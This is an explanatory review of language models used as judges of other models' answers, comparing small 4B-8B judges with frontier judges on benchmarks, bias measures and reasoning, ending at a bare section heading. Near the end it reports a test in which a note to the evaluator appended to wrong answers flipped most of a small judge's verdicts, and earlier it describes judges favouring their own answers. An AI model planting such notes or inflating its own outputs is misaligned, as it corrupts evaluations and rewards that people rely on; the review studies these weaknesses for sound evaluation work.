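# Small reasoning models as judges of language model answers, compared with frontier judges

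## How a language model judges answers and how judges are tested

A language model judge is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) prompted or trained to rate an answer or choose the best of several. Researchers began using these judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because many chatbot requests, such as writing a travel post or explaining inflation, have no answer key that a program could check. The usual judge is a large proprietary model accessed over the internet for a fee. Small judges have about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and many are open, meaning anyone can download and run them. Whether a small judge can replace a frontier judge, one of the strongest models available at the time of a study, depends on the task and on how success is measured.

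### Uses of a judge

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for judges. The first is ranking models on a leaderboard, where several models answer the same prompts and the judge's verdicts determine which model ranks higher. The second is best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers to one prompt and the user receives the one the judge puts first. The third is training, where the judge's verdict becomes a reward that pushes a model toward one kind of answer.

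In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, a reward model traditionally does the third job. It outputs a single number for an answer instead of text. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the standard recipe. People choose between two answers to a prompt, and training adjusts the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ so that the probability of people preferring the first answer comes out as

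$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

A judge that writes its verdict in words can provide the same signal as a reward model, so many test sets for judges began as test sets for reward models.

A leaderboard averages over many verdicts, so errors that favour no particular model tend to cancel out, but best-of-N selection requires ranking the answers to a single prompt correctly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but using them to select the best of four answers captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts draw high scores for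 all their answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

### The case for a small judge

An obvious attraction of small judges is their lower cost. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), an audit of 21 judges, gives list prices for April 2026. A million input tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) cost $0.20 with Qwen 3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, and $5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At 1,500 input tokens a prompt, judging 10,000 pairs of answers in both orders would cost $6 with Qwen and $150 with Claude.

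Large models can also be cheap. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, with 120 billion parameters, cost 15 cents in the same list. The list leaves out output tokens because the judges in the audit returned short verdicts, but output tokens make up much of the cost of a judge that reasons for a thousand tokens before each verdict. A small model writes faster than a large one on the same machine because it needs less arithmetic per token, but a long chain of reasoning can cancel out that advantage.

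An organisation that runs the judge on its own computers gains privacy and stability, however long the judge's outputs are. It need not send customer messages or medical notes to an outside company, and it decides when the judge changes. Norman and colleagues warn that providers update hosted models, sometimes without announcing it, and describe their own results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. A downloaded model stays the same, so this year's scores remain comparable with last year's.

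The names "4B" and "8B" give the number of parameters in billions, which determines how much memory a model needs. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so an 8B model fills about 16 gigabytes and a 4B model about 8. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits cuts those figures to roughly 4 and 2 gigabytes. Running a model takes more than this, because the software also needs working memory that grows with the length of the text. A hardware guide on Mintlify, a documentation site, lists an older 7B Qwen model at 8.2 gigabytes in 4-bit form and 11.2 in 8-bit form. It calls the 4-bit version a tight fit for consumer graphics cards with 8 to 12 gigabytes and recommends both versions for a 24-gigabyte card.

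### Pairwise, pointwise and listwise judging

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, judge two answers to an arithmetic problem. A customer buys five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45, and the task is to find the total cost. One answer gave a total of 115 dollars and the other 295. Both are wrong, since the correct total is 280 dollars.

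In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question with two answers and names the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. In this case, GPT-4 was prompted to give a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. On correctness, the right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 chose the second answer and called it correct. Its explanation correctly listed the three subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but gave their sum as 295, the figure in that answer. When given the question alone, GPT-4 answered 280.

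In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 10, and the answers are then ranked by score. A sound judge would give both totals a low score, showing that neither is good, which it could not show by only choosing between them. In listwise judging, the prompt contains three or more answers and asks the judge to pick the best or rank them all. If the list included a third answer of 280 dollars, a sound judge would rank it first.

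Zheng and colleagues point out that in pairwise judging, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs for each question but need only ten scores. However, scoring produces ties. In Landesberg's data, the scores tied in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, the judge captured 21.1% of the possible gain with scoring and 61.2% with pairwise judging.

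Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, attribute many ties to using only the model's most likely score. A model assigns a probability to every possible score and then prints the most likely one. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both receive a 7, though their average scores are 7.4 and 6.6. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, and the average was higher for the right answer in 69% of those ties. Using the averages raised accuracy on the whole benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3%. The method needs the model's probabilities, which are always available for open models but not for many hosted ones.

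There is also evidence against pairwise comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took lower-quality answers and added distracting features that judges tend to like. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in 9%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) showed 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each, to two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The models' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the same models often named a clear winner when they had to choose. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so the result describes hard cases, which are common when a leaderboard compares two good models.

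Whether a judge does better by choosing between answers or by scoring them also seems to depend on its size. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o did better on RewardBench when it chose (90.5%) than when it scored (88.0%), while Llama-3.1-8B did better when it scored (79.3%) than when it chose (at most 74.2%). They argue that comparison requires a more powerful judge, one that can make use of seeing both answers. However, they tested ordinary chat models, and long reasoning might give a small judge some of the ability it lacks.

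### What reasoning adds

A reasoning judge writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict. Almost any chat model will do a little of this on request (chain-of-thought prompting), but developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Some models offer both modes. According to an NVIDIA developer guide, Qwen 3 reasons by default and answers directly when the user adds "/no_think" to the prompt.

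The bookstore sum suggests why reasoning could help, and Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in 6 of 20 when prompted to solve the problem first, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution it had written in a separate session. The difference between 6 and 3 is too small to support a conclusion. However, in many cases GPT-4 repeated the exact mistake in an answer it could see while solving the problem.

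Wang and colleagues found that reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. When they calculated each score by averaging over the judge's probabilities, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. After writing an explanation, the model puts nearly all its probability on one score, so the average loses the finer information in the spread of probabilities. Explanations did help the small models choose between two answers. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, agreed with people on 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs with an explanation and on 33.4% without one. The explanations were brief and came from models without special training in reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a trained reasoning model of the same size would judge.

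### How GPT-4 became the yardstick

A large proprietary model became the default judge because of the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from role-play to mathematics. They then collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to vote on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 was also much cheaper than human judges.

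The 85% figure somewhat overstates GPT-4's agreement with people. It excludes ties and every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped, which left 859 of 1,343 votes. With all votes included, GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but the rates fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement also rose with the gap in ability between the two models being compared, from about 70% for models of similar strength to close to 100% for the most unequal pairs. The six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant.

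Even in 2023, weaker judges scored fairly well on this measure. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users on 87% of non-tied votes, Anthropic's first Claude on 84% and GPT-3.5 on 83%. GPT-4 stood out for giving usable verdicts more often, with 1,944 non-tied votes compared with 1,475 for Claude and 1,567 for GPT-3.5.

The same study named the biases that later work has gone on measuring.

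Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude for 24%. All three tended to favor the first answer. Such similar answers are an especially hard test, because position has less effect when one answer is much better than the other.

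Verbosity bias is a tendency to favor longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. In one test, researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

Self-preference, which the study called self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion because they had so little data, which left the question to later experiments with better controls.

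### Measures

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. For pairwise judging, accuracy in one order doesn't show whether the judge would still be right if the answers were swapped. For example, a judge might compare 100 pairs, each with one right answer, in two rounds. The right answer always comes first in the prompt in round one and second in round two. The judge might get 70 pairs right in the first round, 66 in the second and 50 in both.

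| | Right in second round | Wrong in second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in first round | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong in first round | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Position-consistent accuracy counts only the pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, so here it is 50%. The judge gets another 14 pairs wrong in both orders and changes its choice between orders on the remaining 36, so its flip rate is 36%. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right in either order but only 25% right in both, so a position-consistent accuracy of 50% is above chance. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, because it is wrong in one of the two orders for every pair.

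The same 200 verdicts can yield quite different accuracy figures. Average accuracy over the two rounds is 68%. Excluding the 36 inconsistent pairs, as was done for GPT-4's 85% figure, the judge is right on 50 of the remaining 64, or 78%. Anyone comparing judges across studies has to check how each study calculates accuracy. Tan and colleagues run every pair in both orders and count a contradiction as an error, whereas *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports accuracy over a single random order.

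A flip rate also differs from position bias, which Norman and colleagues define as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer. In the example, the judge reverses itself on 36 of the 100 pairs, but it picks the first answer in 104 of 200 verdicts, or 52%, so its position bias is only 0.02. The flips mostly cancel out because 20 favour the first position and 16 favour the second.

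Yagubyan uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of repeated trials on the same pair that disagree with the majority verdict. That rate averaged 13.6% and exceeded 20% on 28% of the questions. A reliable majority verdict took 11 trials on average. The trials also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of this instability may be due to position bias rather than chance.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

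$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 90% of the labels are "A", a judge that always answers "A" agrees with 90% of them but has a kappa of 0. With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.5, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With three such labels, $p_e$ is one third, and GPT-4's 66% agreement on all the MT-Bench votes would correspond to a kappa of about 0.49.

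In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) show that raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is. They had judges mark answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect against a reference answer, and measured the judges' agreement with people using Scott's pi, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers, but its pi was 0.59, compared with 0.96 for human raters. Some judges with over 90% agreement still gave a model an overall score that differed from the human score by more than 10 points.

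For leaderboards the order of the models matters more than any single verdict, and rank correlation measures how well two orders match. Spearman's version is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In this formula $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks in the two lists. If two neighbours in a list of nine trade places, $\rho$ is 0.98. Mistral 7B reached that value when Thakur and colleagues had it rank nine models, although its pi on single answers was 0.66. A judge that is equally too strict or too lenient with every model can still put the models in the right order. Kendall's version of rank correlation is the share of model pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

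### Benchmarks

All these measures compare the judge with a label, which records either the answer a person liked better (a preference label) or the answer that is objectively right (a correctness label). Preference labels cover tone, clarity and everything else that people care about, but disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on some older preference sets to between 60 and 70%, according to Lambert and colleagues. Tan and colleagues add that on hard mathematics or code, a hurried rater may reward whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. Correctness labels avoid both problems but can only be used for questions that have a right answer.

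MT-Bench has preference labels, the expert votes already described.

RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four areas: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The labels are mostly based on correctness, as when working code is paired with buggy code, but much of the chat section pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Random guessing scores 50%.

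*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. It uses 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and previously unpublished. The judge usually has to find the one right answer among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The labels record correctness in a broad sense that includes following instructions exactly and refusing harmful requests. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. One of the six parts contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a scorer strongly favours one of them.

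JudgeBench has correctness labels for 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tan and colleagues built it by having GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and keeping the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Both answers in a pair therefore come from one model and share a style, which removes an easy clue and prevents self-preference from affecting the comparison. However, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself to judge. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) describes a second set of 270 pairs from Claude models. With 350 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, so small gaps between judges on this benchmark are weak evidence that one is better.

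*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has one part for preference labels and one for correctness labels. The preference part holds 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 models. The correctness part uses five existing tests whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 sampled answers to each prompt. Frick and colleagues also trained language models with different reward models and let the public vote on the results. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

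*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has correctness labels and separates substance from style. Each of its 1,327 prompts comes with a right answer and a subtly wrong one, both in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The hardest comparisons pair a right answer with a wrong one written in a more elaborate style. On these, Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models of the time, scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In one example, an 8B reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

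## An 8B judge among 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues tested an open 8B judge in the same way as the frontier judges of spring 2026. Their audit covered 21 judges from nine providers and produced about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. The smallest judge of known size was Qwen 3 8B, and the strongest included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All 21 judges used the same prompt template and ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token.

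To measure agreement with the labels, Norman and colleagues had each judge compare 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, 2,981 from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench, once each. They shuffled the order of the RewardBench answers because the standard code always puts the better answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. To measure consistency, they had 17 of the judges compare the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times in both orders. In a separate bias audit on MT-Bench, they tested whether the position or length of an answer affected each of the 21 judges' verdicts.

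### A small gap on preferences, a large gap on correctness

The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the label.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 82.9% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

Qwen trails Gemini by 4 points on MT-Bench, the preference benchmark. The gap is wider on the two benchmarks that mainly test correctness, at 13 points on RewardBench and 32 on JudgeBench.

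The gap on MT-Bench is small partly because people disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can score. Two people agreed on only 81% of the non-tied votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, so even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match only 81 to 89% of individual votes. It would match 81% if people were unanimous on 62% of the answer pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 89% if they split 89 to 11 on every pair. The 21 judges in the audit score between 78.8 and 85.1%, so a frontier judge has little room to score higher than the others.

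MT-Bench pairs also tend to be easy to tell apart because the models behind them differ widely in ability. A judge can often find the preferred answer by noticing which is clearer or more complete. That doesn't work on JudgeBench, where both answers come from one model, so a judge that can't work out the solution has little basis for choosing. If a judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the right answer, Qwen's 64.5% means that it recognised the right answer in 29% of pairs, and Gemini's 96.4% means that it did so in 93%.

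Parameter count alone doesn't explain the JudgeBench results. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.4% and the larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 65.6%. The margin of error on Qwen's score is about five points, too wide to separate the three judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so anyone who chose it for its MT-Bench result would have had a poor judge of mathematics or code.

### Why kappa is so low on MT-Bench

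Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, Cohen's kappa is 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Qwen's raw agreement is 81.0%, for example, but its kappa is only 0.406. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (the first answer, the second answer or a tie). They write that agreement of 80 to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

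The formula for kappa gives a much higher figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.81 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.72$$

To bring kappa down to 0.406, chance agreement would have to be 68%. The gap between agreement and kappa can also be written as

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e\,(1 - p_o)}{1 - p_e}$$

With two equally common labels, chance correction lowers a judge's score by its error rate. With three, it lowers the score by half the error rate, or about 10 points for Qwen. Chance correction alone therefore can't produce a gap of 40 points.

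Ties explain most of the difference, because the raw agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew 4,000 pairs from the MT-Bench votes, of which 900, or 22.5%, had no winner. If the audit's pairs had the same share of ties and Qwen never declared one, Qwen would agree with people on 81% of the remaining 77.5%, which is 63% of all pairs. Chance agreement would be 39%, and kappa would be 0.39, close to the published 0.406.

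If both measures left out ties, Qwen's kappa would be 0.62. By this estimate, chance correction accounts for about 19 points of the 40-point gap and the treatment of ties for the other 21. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the calculation with ties included gives 0.44, but the published kappa is 0.511. Gemini probably declared ties in some of the same cases as people did, so part of its lead in kappa may come from using the tie option well.

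JudgeBench has no ties in its labels, and Qwen's kappa of 0.289 there is what we would expect from its accuracy. Gemini's accuracy of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the published kappa is 0.841, possibly because the accuracy figure excludes pairs on which the judge named no winner. If Gemini named no winner on 5% of pairs, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 92%, still 27 points above Qwen's.

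Reporting kappa is good practice, but it should be compared with raw agreement only when both are computed on the same pairs. Qwen's kappa of 0.406 on MT-Bench isn't evidence that most of its 81% agreement is due to chance.

### Position bias and repeatability

Qwen 3 8B has the highest position bias of the 21 judges, at 0.192. It also has the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges in the consistency test, at 0.992. Test-retest reliability measures whether a judge repeats its verdicts on the same pairs. Norman and colleagues calculate it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can compare more than two sets of verdicts.

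| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.038 |

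A judge can have both high repeatability and high position bias, a combination that Norman and colleagues call a paradox. For example, a judge that always chooses the first answer gives the same verdict every time, so its test-retest reliability is perfect, but its accuracy is only 50% if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show mathematically why repetition can't reveal this problem. In their model, a judge's verdict depends on its preference for an answer, $\theta$, and on the pull of the first position, $\beta$. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. They are

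$$\ell_{\text{first}} = 2(\theta + \beta), \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = 2(\theta - \beta)$$

when the answer comes first and second in the prompt. Repeating one order a thousand times gives a precise estimate of $\theta + \beta$ but can't show how much of the sum comes from each part. Swapping the answers can:

$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}} + \ell_{\text{second}}}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{4}$$

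Suppose a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of winning when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, so $\theta$ is 0.45 and $\beta$ is 0.65. Position affects this judge more than the answers do, even if the judge returns the same probabilities on every run.

High repeatability is also unsurprising at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small local judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel's ratings.

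Two judges can have similar flip rates for different reasons. Qwen and MiniMax M2.7 both reverse about 18% of their MT-Bench verdicts when the two answers swap positions. MiniMax's reversals favour the two positions about equally, and it also changes more verdicts than Qwen does when the order stays the same. Nearly all of Qwen's reversals favour the same position, which would give an advantage to any model whose answers always appeared in that position.

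The published position bias figures are probably twice as high as they should be. Position bias is the distance of the first answer's share of verdicts from 50%. A pair with the same winner in both orders adds one verdict to each position, so only flipped pairs can move that share away from 50%, and the bias can't exceed half the judge's flip rate. For Qwen, this limit is 0.095. Nine of the 17 judges have published figures above their limits, but none is much above its full flip rate, as one would expect if the figures had been doubled. Halving them would leave Qwen in last place, with about 60% of its verdicts going to one position.

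On JudgeBench, Qwen's flip rate doubles to 36.7%, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall to about 2%. Subtracting half the flip rate from ordinary accuracy gives an estimate of position-consistent accuracy, which the audit doesn't report, assuming the judge is equally accurate in both orders. By this estimate, Qwen would get about 46% of pairs right in both orders, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 would get about 76% right, and Claude and Gemini about 95%.

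### Does position bias depend on size?

Norman and colleagues observe that small and low-cost models have the most position bias, but the pattern has many exceptions. GPT-5.4-mini has a bias of 0.013, far below the 0.083 of the full GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V3.2, a large model, has a bias of 0.094. The audit includes only one judge of about 8 billion parameters, so it can't show how much of Qwen's bias comes from its size.

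Cao and colleagues compared more sizes, including eight models from the Qwen family. They asked 21 open judges which of two answers had more of some quality, such as clarity or detail, and presented each pair in both orders. The two smallest judges, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, chose the second answer about 80% of the time. They gave the same definite answer in both orders in only 17% and 11% of comparisons, compared with 27% to 64% for the other 19 judges, including a 4B model. Severe position bias therefore seems to appear in models smaller than those counted as small judges here.

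A judge's release date matters too. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges released in 2024 and 2026. They measured the percentage of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, minus the percentage that changed when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, and at most 6 for five language models from 2026. The smallest of the five whose size is known has 27 billion parameters, so the improvement may not extend to small judges.

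Lukassen and colleagues also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single step without writing any text. Two 4B decision models, Kev and Tev1, repeated 100% of their verdicts on one set of prompts. But Tev1 had the highest position bias of the eight decision models, 24 on the same scale, despite an instruction in all the prompts to ignore the order of the answers.

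The simplest remedy for position bias is to show the judge the answers in both orders. If the judge returns probabilities, averaging them across the two orders cancels the effect of position, because each answer appears once in each place. For the decision models, this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points. Developers can also try to reduce the bias itself through reasoning or training.

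Length had little effect in the audit. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and 0.001 for Qwen. Norman and colleagues caution that they tried only one prompt. But when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with extra text, all five judges from 2026 marked it down.

### The validation protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

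1. Report kappa or a similar measure next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching turned off so that the system can't return stored verdicts.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

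The fourth check would do the most to prevent a bad choice of small judge, because Qwen looks adequate on MT-Bench alone. The fifth check is weaker than it appears, because under the stated definition a judge can reverse up to 20% of its verdicts without exceeding a bias of 0.10. Qwen would pass if its published figure is indeed doubled. GPT-4o-mini passes even on the published MT-Bench figures (reliability 0.959, bias 0.047), although it reverses 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

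The protocol also sets no minimum for accuracy or kappa, so a judge can complete every check and still be wrong too often to be useful. Position-consistent accuracy on a sample of the user's task would be a more direct test, since it penalises both wrong verdicts and verdicts that change when the order of the answers is swapped.

### What the audit shows about reasoning

The audit's main limitation as evidence about small reasoning judges is that Qwen 3 8B didn't reason, because Norman and colleagues added "/no_think" to its prompts. They also turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4 and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 reasons at length only on request, and they didn't request it. They wanted to compare judges on equal terms and stop long reasoning from using up the space for the verdict.

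Qwen's results are therefore a baseline for an 8B judge without reasoning. They don't show how much of the 32-point gap on JudgeBench the model could close by working through each problem before judging the answers.

The paper's configuration table doesn't list reasoning as suppressed for two larger models, GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7. They scored 85.4% and 86.8% on JudgeBench, above GPT-5.4's 81.2%, though GPT-5.4 did slightly better than both on MT-Bench. Reasoning could account for this pattern, since checking a solution takes more work than noticing which answer reads better, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

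Norman and colleagues also predicted that three models capable of reasoning would have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The other two, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, had reasoning turned off, so their results are weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces position bias.

### Newer models in late 2026

More recently, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning on and off, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

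| Judge | Reasoning | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 81.5% | 65.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | On | not tested | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Off | 83.1% | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | On | not tested | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On | not tested | 94.7% | 88.5% |

Without reasoning, the newer 4B model performs almost the same as Qwen 3 8B in the audit. It is within two points of GPT-5.6 on MT-Bench and 19 points behind on JudgeBench. Reasoning raises its JudgeBench score by 18 points, to the level of GPT-5.6 without reasoning. When both models reason, the gap is 9 points on JudgeBench and 3 on RewardBench 2.

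Reasoning improved the scores but was slow, with a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a shared laptop graphics processor. Subramanian limited reasoning to about 4,000 tokens and had to force a verdict in 26 to 63% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so a higher limit might have raised the scores further. He also gave the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-4B each pair in only one order, so we can't tell from this test whether reasoning made it less sensitive to the order of the answers.

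Cao and colleagues obtained a similar result for Qwen3.5-4B on JudgeBench. It scored 81.2%, compared with 93.5% for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and 66.9% for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion. Qwen probably reasoned in this test, since its score is close to Subramanian's figure with reasoning and far from the one without. On a set of votes by Chatbot Arena users, the 4B model and Kimi K3 were almost equal, at 63.6% and 64.0%, but the gap was wider on some other preference sets.

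Scoring rules can hide or exaggerate such gaps. Cao and colleagues report 54.8% for Qwen3.5-4B on MT-Bench, while Subramanian reports 81.5%. Both left out pairs that people had called a tie, but Cao and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong if they couldn't extract a winner from it, and probably also if the judge declared a tie. Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored 51.3% under the same rules, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain the low scores.

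Training to reason doesn't always produce a good small judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, an older reasoning model, scored 50.6% on JudgeBench in the tests by Cao and colleagues, no better than guessing. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found similar weakness in older small models on a different task, which was to mark single answers, for example as harmful or harmless. After an initial test of correctness, they eliminated every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer except Qwen2.5 7B, even though they had set a lower standard for small models than for large ones. The eliminated models included a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1.

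Small judges may also be easier to manipulate. In each pair, Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the end of the wrong answer. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts, while GPT-5.6 reversed 2.3%. Ordinary benchmarks don't contain such notes, so a small judge can agree with people's preferences as often as a frontier judge does and still be unsafe to use when someone writes an answer to influence the verdict.

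## Qwen 3 judges with reasoning switched on and off

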